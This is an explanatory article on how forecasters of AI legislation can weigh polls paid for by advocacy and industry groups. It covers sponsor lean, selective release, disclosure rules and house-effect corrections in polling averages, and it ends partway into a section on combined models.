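# How to weigh advocacy-sponsored polls when forecasting AI regulation

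## Who pays for AI polls and what a forecaster wants from them

Campaigning organisations pay for many of the polls on artificial intelligence (AI) policy in the United States, and they choose which results the public sees. In August 2024 the California legislature was considering Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to test them for safety and made the developers liable for catastrophic harm. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of 1,000 California voters on 4 and 5 August found 65% in favour and 25% against. Four days later the polling firm Bold Decision began interviewing 1,005 of the state's likely voters, and *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported 28% in favour and 46% against.

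The AI Policy Institute campaigns for stricter AI rules. Rosenblatt's memo leaves out who paid for the Bold Decision poll, but the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, was promoting the poll's figures to the press just before the final floor votes. The subject here is how a gap of that size arises and what someone forecasting AI legislation should do with the two numbers.

### The sponsors

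The sponsor of a poll is the organisation that pays for it and usually decides whether to publish it. The pollster is the firm that carries it out. An advocacy poll is one whose sponsor campaigns on the question being polled. Most sponsors of advocacy polls on AI are pro-caution groups, which campaign for stricter rules.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that Daniel Colson founded, has been unusually frank about why it polls. In the mission statement under its SB 1047 release, it wrote that it would channel public feeling about AI and "pressure lawmakers to take action", and that the field lacked a body to "both gauge and shape public opinion". AIPI's later *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, describes the institute more neutrally as a source of independent research and polling.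 AIPI's *New Polling* (2026) mentions a sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, that does the advocacy. This doesn't make the interviews fake, but it does mean that people who want a particular kind of law pick the questions.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, publicises both its own surveys and other organisations' polls. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), one of its own, found that three-quarters of 2,000 adults favoured strong regulation. *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) reports an AIPI poll in which 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it. A forecaster who collects polls from press releases can easily count that poll twice, once from each organisation.

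The Institute for Family Studies, a research group concerned with marriage and children, began its AI polling with a survey of young adults' views on AI romance. It then polled voters on preemption, meaning a federal law or provision that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Institute for Family Studies (2026) lists three such surveys in 2025, in June, September and November. In the November survey, 57% opposed putting preemption into the annual defence bill and 19% supported it, according to a release carried by EIN Presswire (2025).

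Common Sense Media, which advises parents on children's use of media, polled on an earlier version of the same idea. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported that 59% of voters opposed a budget bill's ten-year block on state AI rules. That same month the organisation was leading a coalition of 77 groups against the block. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, focused more narrowly on the Democratic leaders in Congress. Its *Poll* (2025) reported that large majorities of Democratic and independent voters wanted them to fight preemption, at a time when one of the leaders had declined to take a stance.

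The consumer group Public Citizen uses polls in another way. Its *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) combines surveys by many other organizations into a single argument addressed to lawmakers. Some of the surveys in such a collection may be neutral, but the compiler still chooses which surveys, and which of their questions, to include.

Industry groups, which speak for AI or technology companies, are on the other side. TechNet, a trade association of technology firms, commissioned a November 2025 survey of 1,978 registered voters. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) led with the finding that 75% preferred one national AI policy to fifty state ones. TechNet had published a similar figure, 76%, that June (TechNet, 2025). The California Chamber circulated the Bold Decision numbers on SB 1047. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a separate national body,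 wrote to the governor urging him to veto the same bill (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

Published polls on AI rules from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find for other groups that argue the technology companies' case, such as NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the American Edge Project. The same is true of Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI executives and investors. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* put the fund's balance at $31.5 million in mid-2026, and Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* described plans for an eight-figure advertising campaign by its offshoot, Build American AI. Groups that advertise on that scale almost certainly poll in private, but an outsider cannot tell whether the results are unhelpful to them or they see no use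 in publishing. Any estimate of how far industry polls lean therefore has to rest on a handful of surveys.

Sponsors also don't divide neatly into two camps. Anthropic, an AI developer, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safety. CNBC found that the rival political funds both accept some guardrails and differ most over preemption. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reported a survey for the Little Tech Association, a body of about 200 mostly smaller technology companies, in which 71% of adults thought big technology companies too powerful. The association has reason to welcome that result even though it is an industry group. It is safer to record a sponsor's position question by question than to give it one permanent label.

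### Pollsters without a stake

A benchmark poll is one whose sponsor has no declared position on the AI policy in question. Five names come up repeatedly:

- Pew Research Center, which polls its own standing panel of adults. Pew Research Center (2026) gives its purpose as helping the public, the media and decision-makers understand important topics.
- Gallup, a commercial polling company that also publishes surveys with partners.
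- AP-NORC, a joint centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. In Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said government had done too little to regulate AI.
- Quinnipiac University, whose national AI poll of March 2026, published as Quinnipiac University (2026), was a joint project with its own schools of computing and business.

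Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is also useful because it prints the answers from two waves of interviews, in February–March and June–July, side by side, so a reader can compare answers to the same core questions over time. Gallup's September 2025 AI survey, which Public Citizen cites for the finding that 97% want AI safety to be subject to rules, needs a little more care. Gallup ran it jointly with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a foundation that works to keep the United States ahead in technology. The foundation has no obvious stake in whether AI should have safety rules at all, but it would have one in a question about beating China.

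### The vocabulary of a poll

The topline is the published list of every question, with its exact wording and the overall results. The press memo, or press release, is the sponsor's account of the same poll, and it can differ from the topline in small but important ways. In December 2025 the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, asked 1,800 registered voters whether they agreed that AI will "improve the economy". Its topline, *National Tracking Poll* (2026), shows that 38% agreed and 45% disagreed. Its release, *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026), describes the 45% as people who believe AI will make the economy worse. Someone who expects no effect would also have disagreed, so the release claims more than the answers support.

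Net support is the percentage in favour minus the percentage against. For SB 1047 it was +40 in AIPI's poll and −18 in Bold Decision's, a gap of 58 points.

The margin of error describes how far a result may stray because the pollster interviewed a sample and not everybody. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin on a single percentage is at most 98/√n points. With 1,005 interviews that gives 3.09, the figure Rosenblatt printed. AIPI gave 4.9 for almost the same number of interviews, which is what a simple random sample of only 400 would yield; weighting a sample to match the population can widen the margin in this way. The margin on net support is larger. If s is the share in support, o the share opposed (both as fractions) and n the number of interviews, it is

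1.96 × √[(s + o − (s − o)²) / n]

or about 8 points for AIPI (taking n as 400) and 5 for Bold Decision. Combining them gives a margin of about 10 points on the difference between the two polls.

The 10-point margin may overstate the poll's precision. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, restricts the term "margin of sampling error" to samples in which everyone has a known chance of selection, which excludes online panels that people join by choice. Kennedy (2024), in *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations*, says that reported margins are usually too small for ordinary polls as well, and cites other researchers' proposal to double them. Doubling the margin to 20 points still leaves it far below the 58-point gap, so chance in the sampling cannot be the main explanation.

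A house effect is the steady difference between one pollster's results and those of other polls taken at the same time. *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?*, published on election forecaster Nate Silver's site, Silver Bulletin, put the pollster Morning Consult's house effect in autumn 2024 at 1.2 points towards Kamala Harris. Sponsor lean, by contrast, is the average difference, in the sponsor's favour, between the polls a sponsor publishes and a benchmark.

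Two Morning Consult polls show why the sponsor and the polling firm need separate names. In the firm's November 2025 poll for TechNet, 75% supported a single national policy. In its poll for the Tech Oversight Project less than a month later, 57% wanted states to be able to pass AI laws and 24% wanted them barred from doing so. The firm and the type of respondent were the same, but the sponsor and the questions had changed. Silver Bulletin likewise bases its correction for partisan polls on the sponsor and, with rare exceptions, ignores which firm did the interviewing.

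Selective release, also called the file-drawer problem, means publishing only the favourable polls or questions. Silver Bulletin's *Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"* describes how this happens in election campaigns. Campaigns poll often, get some good results through sampling noise alone, and give those results to reporters. The average of the published polls can therefore be wrong even if each one is reported honestly. Outsiders seldom learn about the withheld polls, but Good Morning America reported that a memo from Bernie Moreno's Senate campaign inadvertently mentioned an earlier, weaker poll that the campaign had never made public.

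A slanted survey is not necessarily a push poll. AAPOR (2022) reserves that term for telemarketing in disguise, in which callers ask very large numbers of people, often many thousands, one or a few loaded questions and have no real interest in the answers. Message testing is legitimate research in which a campaign tries out arguments, some of them harsh, on a sample of typically 400 to 1,500 people. The Bold Decision survey was run by a named firm and interviewed 1,005 people, so it is much closer to message testing. Its responses are real data, but a forecaster has to work out what the respondents were answering.

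### Answers, opinion and law

A forecaster may want to learn from a poll what the public thinks, how it would vote on a measure, or whether a law will pass. These are different questions, and each inference from one to the next adds error.

To infer opinion from poll answers, a forecaster has to allow for who took part, how the question was worded, what came before it and what the sponsor withheld. This is harder for AI than for presidential candidates, because many respondents know little about the subject. In the Tech Oversight Project's poll, 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and one of the best-known people in the industry. Such respondents may be forming their view of a bill from the two or three sentences in the question.

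To predict a vote from an opinion poll, a forecaster has to guess what people would do after a real campaign, with advertising from both sides and unknown turnout. Most AI bills never go to voters. The governor vetoed SB 1047 after the legislature passed it, so there was no public vote to show which August poll was closer.

A proposal with 65% support in a poll does not necessarily have a 65% chance of becoming law. Its passage depends on legislators, committee chairs, party leaders and governors, who also weigh how much voters care about the issue. AIPI conceded in its mission statement that AI was less salient than other political issues. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy, and a December 2025 poll with net support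 of +48 for more regulation. Yet that same December, President Trump signed an order to restrict state AI laws.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster's estimate of opinion is typically off by 5 points, and that votes on ballot measures typically differ from prior opinion by 8 points. If the two errors are independent, the predicted vote will typically be off by √(5² + 8²), or about 9.4 points. A lean that all the available polls share is worse, because averaging more of them doesn't remove it.

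Forecasters with money at stake sometimes skip these steps. Washington Monthly (2026) recounts an August 2026 congressional primary in Hawaii that no independent pollster surveyed. Two days before the vote, someone leaked a challenger's internal polls, the later of which had him 7 points ahead. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi pushed his chance of winning to 70%, and he lost by 21 points. Those traders only had to predict a vote from a poll, while forecasters of AI regulation also have to predict what legislators and governors will do.

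## How far sponsored election polls lean, and why

Election polls are the best place to measure a sponsor's lean because campaigns publish a lot of them, and analysts can compare them with independent polls of the same race and later with the vote count. Published estimates run from about 2 to 6 points, but much of that range arises because some analysts measure the lean on one candidate's share of the vote and others on the lead, which is that share minus the opponent's. If a poll overstates the sponsor's candidate by 2 points and understates the opponent by 2, the lean is 2 points on the share and 4 on the lead. Net support for a bill is support minus opposition, so anyone applying these estimates to AI policy needs them measured on the lead.

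### The size of the lean

Silver Bulletin estimates that presidential polls with partisan sponsors exaggerate the favored candidate's margin over the opponent by about 3 points. It finds a somewhat larger lean in races for Congress and lower offices. Nate Silver used a larger figure in 2010, when he wrote that polls released by campaigns were about 6 points more favorable to their candidate than nonpartisan polls from the same time. He suggested adding 6 points to the opponent's margin as a first cut. The economist Waldmann quotes and disputes that rule in *I dare to disagree with Nate Silver*.

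Charles Franklin, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had found almost the same number in races from 2000 and 2002. National Journal's *What Makes A Poll Partisan?* gives his result as 2.9 points in favour of the sponsor's candidate and roughly as much against the opponent, which shifts the lead by nearly 6 points.

FiveThirtyEight, the forecasting site that Silver founded, later produced lower figures. CNN's *What Republican internal polling can actually tell us* (2020) cites a FiveThirtyEight study of internal polls, the ones campaigns commission for their own use. The study found them 4 or 5 points more favourable to the client than a nonpartisan poll of the same race would have been. CNN doesn't specify whether those points are vote share or lead. Lead is more likely, because 4 or 5 points of share would mean 8 to 10 points of lead, well beyond every other estimate.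 In 2024 the site, by then called 538, subtracted 2 points from the sponsor's party in House polls and added 2 to the other party. It closed the next year, according to Ballotpedia. FiftyPlusOne, a newer forecasting site, looked at all House and Senate polls since 1998 and found that campaigns and partisan groups overestimate support for their own side by about 2 points.

| Estimate | Polls | Lean on the lead |
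|---|---|---|
| Charles Franklin | Races in 2000 and 2002 | About 6 |
| Nate Silver, 2010 | Polls that campaigns released | About 6 |
| FiveThirtyEight, via CNN | Internal polls | Probably 4 or 5 |
| 538, 2024 | House races | 4 |
| Silver Bulletin, 2024 | Presidential races | About 3 |
| FiftyPlusOne, 2026 | House and Senate races since 1998 | About 4, if the opponent loses as much as the sponsor's side gains |

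The estimates fall over time, but this is weak evidence that sponsors have become more honest, because the analysts covered different offices and FiftyPlusOne's data include the years Franklin studied. For races below the presidency, 4 points on the lead is a reasonable single estimate.

Mitt Romney's 2012 campaign polls don't belong in the table because their lean was measured against the election result, not other polls. A reporter obtained the private numbers after the election, and Silver Bulletin reports that they leaned towards Romney by almost 5 points on average, without specifying whether that means his lead or his share. Public polls also leaned towards him that year, though less, so only part of the 5 points was specific to the campaign's polls.

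Averages also hide some very large misses. In 2014 Eric Cantor, the Republican leader in the House, released a poll that put him 34 points ahead in his primary, and he lost by 11. *Why political journalists shouldn't report on internal polling* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2015) mentions a poll for the Daily Caller, a news site, that had him only 11 points ahead. Compared with that poll, Cantor's leaned 23 points in his favor. Both polls shared the other 22 points of error, which no correction for sponsorship would have removed.

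Something similar happened in Minnesota's Democratic Senate primary in the summer of 2026. Washington Monthly describes a poll that had the lieutenant governor, Flanagan, ahead by 14 points. Its sponsor was an association whose political fund backed her. A firm polling for local television stations had her rival ahead by 2. Answers are less stable in a primary because voters can't choose by party, and turnout is hard to predict. A poll about an unfamiliar AI bill has at least the first problem, so sponsored AI polls probably lean by at least the 3 to 6 points found in general elections, and typically by more.

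### Leans that arise before publication

A campaign's polls can lean even before anyone decides which to publish. Campaigns attract people who believe in their candidate, and Silver Bulletin argues that such people interpret evidence in a partisan way. Staff also have to please their boss. An organisation that fights one election every two or four years gets little feedback on which of its pollsters are good.

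The client may not need an accurate poll. If every state poll favours the client by the same 5 points, the campaign will still spend its money in roughly the right states. Someone testing messages cares even less about the level of support, because they only need to know whether a message raises or lowers it.

Selective release cannot explain the lean in Romney's polls, because nobody had picked them out for publication. According to CJR, Republican pollsters later admitted they had assumed that the high turnout of young and minority voters for Barack Obama in 2008 was a one-off. They seem to have made this assumption sincerely.

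Campaigns can also skew their polls deliberately. HotAir's *When internal polls mislead, a whole campaign may be to blame* (2012) reposts part of a column in which Silver lists the decisions a pollster makes about who will turn out, how to word the question, whether to name minor candidates, and how hard to press undecided voters. Silver suspected that campaigns adjust these until the numbers suit them. CJR adds that a pollster may ask the voting question several times in one interview, with campaign messages in between, and that the campaign can then give reporters the most favorable result.

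A poll for David Crowley, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for governor of Wisconsin in August 2026, shows how far such steps can move a result. Washington Monthly reports that Crowley's own poll first had him losing by nearly 20 points. The pollster then gave respondents some information about Crowley and the front-runner, asked again, and reweighted the sample towards older voters to match the 2022 electorate. The second result was a tie. Crowley's campaign published both results, but if it had released only the second, readers would have seen a tied race.

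Timing can also make a poll lean toward its sponsor. In July 2015 Bobby Jindal's presidential campaign released a poll with him at 8% in Iowa, when almost all independent polls had him at about 2%. The analyst Charlie Cook told CJR that Jindal's side had just spent about $700,000 on television there, so the poll may have accurately measured his support that week.

Independent polls, the benchmark for measuring sponsor lean, can be wrong too. In Michigan's 2026 Senate primary, polls from Abdul El-Sayed's side forecast a double-digit win, and several late independent polls agreed. He won by one point. A pollster who had worked for a group supporting El-Sayed said afterwards that his own turnout model had included too few older, poorer and rural voters. Washington Monthly suggests that independent pollsters may have herded, meaning that they held back or adjusted results that strayed from the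 consensus. If so, the polls from El-Sayed's side pulled the benchmark towards their own results, and comparing the two would understate the sponsor's lean.

### What selective release can do by itself

Harrison Hickman, a pollster for John Edwards's 2008 presidential campaign, testified in May 2012 that he had sent aides, supporters and journalists the most favourable public polls he could find, including some he thought unreliable. He had already told Edwards privately that the campaign had no real chance. According to a report of the testimony quoted by the political scientist John Sides, Hickman regarded the polls "as something that could be used as propaganda for the campaign". Other organisations had conducted these polls, so a campaign group could do the same when compiling published surveys on AI, without commissioning any itself.

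*In defense of internal polling* (Askarinam, 2024) quotes Natalie Jackson of the Democratic polling firm GQR, who concedes that a campaign is probably being strategic when it picks a poll to release, "but it's still an accurate poll". The election analyst Nathan Gonzales argues in the same article that partisan pollsters have more to lose than a university does, because campaigns spend millions based on their numbers. Nevada's 2010 Senate race provides some evidence for this. The columnist Jon Ralston saw Harry Reid's private polling, judged it better than the public polls and correctly predicted that Reid would win.

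But clients pay for accurate polls for their own private use, then choose which ones to publish. Even if Jackson is right about every individual poll, the published ones can still be too favourable on average. The size of this effect can be calculated with basic statistics.

Take two candidates who are exactly tied, and a pollster who interviews 1,000 people, all with a preference. The formula for the margin on net support, without the 1.96, gives the standard error of the lead: √(1/1000), or about 3.2 points. Now suppose the sponsor commissions k such polls and publishes only the best. On average the published lead is too high by 3.2 × e, where

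e = k × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

is the expected value of the largest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Here φ is the density of that distribution, Φ is its cumulative probability, and the integral runs over all values of x.

| Polls taken | Overstatement in standard errors | Overstatement of the lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.7 |
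| 4 | 1.03 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.7 |

The 3-point lean in presidential polls is about what one would see if each campaign took three or four honest polls and published the most favorable. That doesn't prove campaigns do this, since optimistic turnout models could produce the same average. The lean would also grow more slowly with each additional poll, and the most favorable of 1,000 polls would overstate the lead by only about 10 points.

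Real polls scatter more than this textbook case. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues) compared 4,221 late polls with the results of 608 state-level races. The typical error was 3.5 points on a candidate's share of the two-party vote, about twice what the reported margins implied. All the polls of a race shared part of that error, around 2 points on average. A sponsor picking among its own polls can exploit only the part that varies from poll to poll.

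If the shared errors follow a normal curve, an average size of 2 points corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.5. That leaves √(3.5² − 2.5²), or about 2.4 points, of scatter on the share and 4.9 on the lead. With that much scatter, the better of two polls for the sponsor overstates the lead by 2.8 points on average, so a sponsor would have to withhold only one. The 2.8 points is a rough upper limit, because the scatter includes differences between polling firms, which a sponsor that always hires the same firm cannot exploit, and the polls seem to have been smaller than 1,000 interviews on average.

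A sponsor may also publish everything above some threshold and nothing below it. If the true lead is μ, the threshold is c and the standard error is σ, the average lean of the published polls follows from the mean of a truncated normal distribution:

lean = σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − μ)/σ

1 − Φ(a) is the fraction of its polls that a sponsor publishes. With σ at 3.2 points, a sponsor that publishes only polls that overstate support for its side publishes half of its polls, and those lean by 2.5 points on average. If it publishes only polls that overstate support by at least one standard error, it publishes 16%, and those lean by 4.8 points. A 3-point lean corresponds to publishing about 40% of polls.

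Sponsors don't know the true margin, so a more natural threshold for publishing a poll is whether it supports a headline such as "our candidate is ahead". Suppose the candidate is really 6 points behind. About one poll in 35 will show him ahead by chance, and those polls will give him an average lead of 1.2 points, a lean of more than 7. If he is really 6 points ahead, nearly every poll will show him ahead, and the lean is only about 0.2. The weaker a sponsor's real position, the more its published polls overstate it. Subtracting the same amount from every sponsored poll therefore corrects too much for the popular side and too little for the unpopular one.

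The same calculation applies when a sponsor chooses among differently worded questions, with σ as the spread between wordings. If, for illustration, reasonable descriptions of a bill give net support with a standard deviation of 10 points, the most favorable of four would overstate net support by about 10 points. Choice of wording might therefore produce a gap as wide as the one on SB 1047, which sampling noise alone could not.

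Waldmann makes a good objection to any correction for selective release. If both campaigns run the same number of equally good polls and follow the same publishing rule, their opposite biases cancel in the average. When only one side publishes, the other side's silence is evidence that its poll was disappointing. Subtracting 6 points from the published poll leaves that evidence out.

HuffPost's *Dueling Partisan Polls Confirm A Toss-Up In Illinois Senate Race* reports two partisan polls from the 2010 race. One from Mark Kirk's campaign had him ahead by 9 points, and one from the Democratic side had his opponent ahead by 3. The midpoint, Kirk by 3, lay within the range of the 17 independent polls taken since June. Including both partisan polls moved HuffPost's trend line by only about a point.

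The argument depends on knowing that the silent side did poll, and on both sides having similar budgets. Waldmann also concedes that it would stop working if people adopted it, because campaigns would then gain more by manipulating their numbers. Silence can also mislead. In October 2020, CNN noted that Democrats had released about 75% of that autumn's internal House polls and inferred that Republicans were not doing well, but Republicans gained House seats that November. The problem is worse for AI, because outsiders often can't tell whether industry groups have polled on a bill.

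### What disclosure rules catch

The code of ethics of AAPOR, the American survey researchers' association, asks members to disclose who paid for a poll, who carried it out, the exact wording of the questions, the population and sampling method, the dates, the number of interviews and the weighting. The British Polling Council, to which many British polling firms belong, requires members to publish their tables and question wording once a client has made the results public. This rule also covers private polls, so a client who leaks a headline figure can oblige the firm to publish the details behind it.

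These rules are quite effective against tampering within a single poll. A reader who has the full questionnaire in order can see if respondents heard three arguments for a bill before the pollster asked about it. A description of the weighting gives the reader at least a chance to notice an odd turnout assumption. Askarinam recommends checking the exact wording, whether respondents could choose "none of the above" and especially what they heard before the voting question.

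Neither set of rules requires a client to reveal a poll it has kept entirely private, or to state how many polls it took. A poll that fully discloses its methods can therefore still be the most favorable of five. Registering each poll before interviews begin, as medical researchers register trials, would show how many a sponsor had run, but neither body requires it. The rules also bind pollsters, not the groups that hire them, so a sponsor can choose a firm that has signed up to neither. A series of polls on a fixed schedule gives some protection, because readers can notice when one is missing.

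### Whether readers discount the lean

If everyone knew how to discount sponsored polls, the lean would do little harm. Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues tested this in laboratory elections with 375 students, reported in *Can Biased Polls Distort Electoral Results?* In each election, fifteen voters chose between two candidates. All of them knew how close each candidate was to their own political position, but only seven knew the candidates' quality. Before each vote, the researchers ran five polls of up to four randomly chosen voters each, from which the other eight could infer which candidate was better. Participants earned more money when the winner was good and close to their own position.

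In the control sessions the researchers showed everyone all five polls or, in one experiment, two chosen at random. In the treatment sessions they showed only the two polls most favourable to K. All the polls were genuine, so this is a direct test of selective release.

K's share of the vote rose by 16 points in the first experiment and 8.6 in the second, where voters had no warning of the selection. In the third, the researchers explained the selection rule beforehand and gave an example. K's share still rose by 6.1 points, and K won 64% of the elections instead of 57%. The rise in vote share was statistically significant, but the rise in wins was not.

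In the third experiment, the polls that voters saw gave K an average of 74.5%, and voters predicted 68.7%. In the control sessions, which displayed all the polls, the average was 59.7%. Voters who knew about the selection therefore removed about 6 of the 15 points it had added, or two-fifths. Their correction did not clearly improve over fifteen rounds of comparing polls with results. Voters also did not turn against K out of annoyance, although some of the researchers' colleagues had predicted they would.

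These percentages can't be applied directly outside the laboratory. Polls of four people are so noisy that picking the best two distorts them far more than it would polls of 1,000. Real voters also have loyalties that the students lacked, which may well make the discounting worse. Good Authority's *If my candidate is behind the poll must be biased* describes an experiment in which 299 people read about two equally good polls, one with Hillary Clinton ahead and one with Donald Trump ahead. Seventy per cent recognised that the polls were equally accurate. The rest nearly always preferred the poll that favoured their own party, so they mainly discounted results they disliked.

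Traders on prediction markets ought to do better, since they lose money when they are wrong. But Political Wire's *Why Polling Chaos Could Create Big Problems for Politics* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that these markets also create an incentive for untrustworthy or even fake polls, while good polling has become more expensive.

The clearest example is the August 2026 Hawaii primary between Representative Ed Case and his challenger, state senator Jarrett Keohokalole. Kalshi traders gave Keohokalole a 70% chance of winning two days or less before he lost by 21 points. Washington Monthly reports that the earlier of the two leaked polls, from early July, had Case 8 points ahead. Including it made Keohokalole's 7-point lead in late July look like momentum. The late July poll missed the result by 28 points. Even if it had only 400 interviews, that is more than five standard errors, so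 sampling error cannot explain it. Either opinion moved sharply in the last days or something was wrong with the poll.

The traders may not have taken the polls at face value. In its 2024 House forecast, 538 expected an error of about 8 points on the margin in each seat. With that error, a 7-point lead taken at face value gives the leader about an 81% chance of winning. Subtracting 4 points for the sponsor's lean lowers the chance to 65%. The price of 70% lies between the two, as it would if traders had partly discounted the polls. The standard correction would have helped a little, but it comes from averages over many races, mostly general elections that independent pollsters also covered. This race had two leaked polls, both from the challenger's side, and no independent poll to compare them with. It was also a primary against an incumbent, and incumbents seldom lose primaries.

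## How polling averages correct for a lean

When many pollsters ask the same question, an analyst can improve on a standard deduction by measuring how much each pollster's results usually differ from the others' and subtracting that difference. Most well-known polling averages work this way. They vary in how soon they rely on a measured difference and in the baseline they measure it from.

### The procedure

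Silver Bulletin publishes a detailed account of its averages of presidential approval and of the generic ballot, the question of which party people want to vote for in the next election to Congress. The site first weights each poll, giving more weight to recent polls, larger samples (with steeply diminishing returns) and firms with good ratings, which reflect past accuracy in elections and membership of professional bodies that promote disclosure. A firm that polls every day soon reaches a cap on its total weight, and further polls only divide that weight, so a sponsor gains little by adding many polls from one firm.

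The site then draws a trend line by local polynomial regression, which fits a short curve to the polls around each date and gives the nearest polls the most weight. The line should follow the polls closely enough to show real change quickly, but not so closely that it jumps with every new result. Silver Bulletin chooses the settings that best predict new polls over the following two weeks. The line is therefore tuned to match later polls, which reflect public opinion only if they are right on average.

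Each firm's average distance from the line is a first estimate of its house effect. The site moves the firm's polls back by some or all of that distance, redraws the line through the adjusted polls, and measures the distances again. It repeats this until the results stop changing.

The repetition is necessary because a leaning firm pulls the line towards itself, which makes its measured distance from the line too small. In an invented example, opinion on a bill stays the same for two weeks. Firm A always finds net support of +10 and firm B always finds +4. In the first week A publishes one poll and B publishes three, and in the second week A publishes three and B publishes one. The loop weights every poll equally and removes every measured distance in full, and it runs as follows.

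| Pass | Week 1 average | Week 2 average | Apparent rise | Firm A's distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 5.5 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| First | 6.6 | 7.4 | 0.75 | 2.81 |
| Second | 6.9 | 7.1 | 0.19 | 2.95 |
| Final | 7 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

Firm B is the same distance away in the other direction. The raw averages show support rising by 3 points in a week when nobody changed their mind, and two passes of the loop remove almost all of that rise.

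Silver Bulletin calculates a separate house effect for each answer option. It reported that in September 2024, YouGov's polls put Kamala Harris 0.6 points below the trend and Donald Trump 0.5 points below it. YouGov had almost no lean on the margin between them, but it found more undecided and third-party voters than other firms did. Correcting each answer separately should matter more for a bill that few people have heard of. A pollster that offers no "don't know" option might add 8 points to both support and opposition, and a correction to net support alone would miss this.

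The adjustment can change who is ahead. Rasmussen Reports had a house effect of 2.6 points towards Trump in 2024, so the site treated a Rasmussen poll with Trump 1 point ahead as roughly a 2-point lead for Harris.

The site normally judges whether a poll is partisan by its sponsor, but it treats all polls from Trafalgar Group and Rasmussen Reports as partisan because both firms have worked with Republican campaigns without fully disclosing it. That is a sensible precedent for a policy poll whose memo leaves out the sponsor.

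Silver Bulletin also excludes polls that ask about the vote only after giving respondents leading information about the candidates. This rule is hard to apply to polls on legislation, because a question about a bill nearly always has to describe the bill, and the description may cause the lean.

### Shrinkage

Two polls that both land 7 points above the trend may reveal a lean, or may just be lucky. If a single poll's lead typically scatters by about 5 points for reasons other than the firm's steady lean, the average of two scatters by 5/√2, or 3.5. A gap of 7 is then suggestive but far from conclusive. Analysts deal with this by shrinkage, which means pulling an estimate based on few polls towards a value they assumed beforehand. A simple version is

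estimated lean = (n × d + k × m) / (n + k)

where n is the number of polls, d is their average distance from the trend, m is the lean assumed beforehand (the prior), and k is the number of polls the assumption counts for.

Silver Bulletin sets m, the assumed lean, at zero for nonpartisan polls. It treats polls with partisan sponsors as "biased until proven unbiased", so it starts them at a nonzero lean, which was about 3 points in its 2024 presidential model.

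If the prior counts as four polls and a sponsor's two polls average 7 points above the trend, the estimated lean is (2 × 7 + 4 × 3) / 6, or 4.3 points, for a partisan sponsor and (2 × 7 + 4 × 0) / 6, or 2.3 points, for a neutral one. The poll results are identical, so the 2-point difference comes entirely from the assumption about the sponsor. With twenty polls at the same average distance, the estimates would be 6.3 and 5.8, so the assumption would hardly matter. Even a partisan sponsor whose first two polls land exactly on the trend gets an estimated lean of 2 points.

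Silver Bulletin's formula uses the total number of people a firm has interviewed, not the number of polls. It removes only a small fraction of the distance for a firm that has surveyed a question once or twice, and close to all of it for one that polls constantly. The assumed lean also varies with the type of poll, and is a net 1.7 points for the generic ballot. The site's 2026 midterm model, which covers races for Congress and governor, uses a harsher prior because the average historical bias is about 4 points. For presidential approval, Silver Bulletin doesn't distinguish between partisan and nonpartisan polls.

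FiftyPlusOne's published formula removes n/(n + 5) of a firm's measured lean, where n is the number of polls, so a firm with five polls has half its lean removed and a firm with fifty has 91% removed. It also allows a firm to lean differently in one particular race, but counts only n/(n + 20) of that difference, because it considers house effects mostly a property of the firm. A firm's record in past election cycles makes up at most about a fifth of the estimate for House races and a tenth for the Senate. FiftyPlusOne also shifts polls with partisan sponsors towards the other party and gives them about half the usual weight.

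This kind of caution can leave some false movement in the average. In the example with firms A and B, each firm has four polls, so FiftyPlusOne's rule would remove 4/9 of the 2.25-point distance, or 1 point, on the first pass. The two weekly averages would become 6 and 8, and 2 of the 3 points of false movement would remain.

The best k depends on the scatter of one firm's polls around its own average, s, and the spread of true leans across firms, τ. If both follow a normal curve, the best k is (s/τ)². A k of 4 or 5 is therefore right if single polls scatter a little over twice as much as firms differ, which is plausible for elections. Policy polls probably differ from one another far more, because each sponsor writes its own question. If sponsors' leans had a spread of 10 points and single polls a scatter of 5, k would be 0.25. A neutral sponsor with two polls 7 points above the trend would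 then have an estimated lean of 6.2 points, compared with 2.3 when k is 4. In that case, using an election average's k would leave most of the lean in place.

### One model in place of a loop

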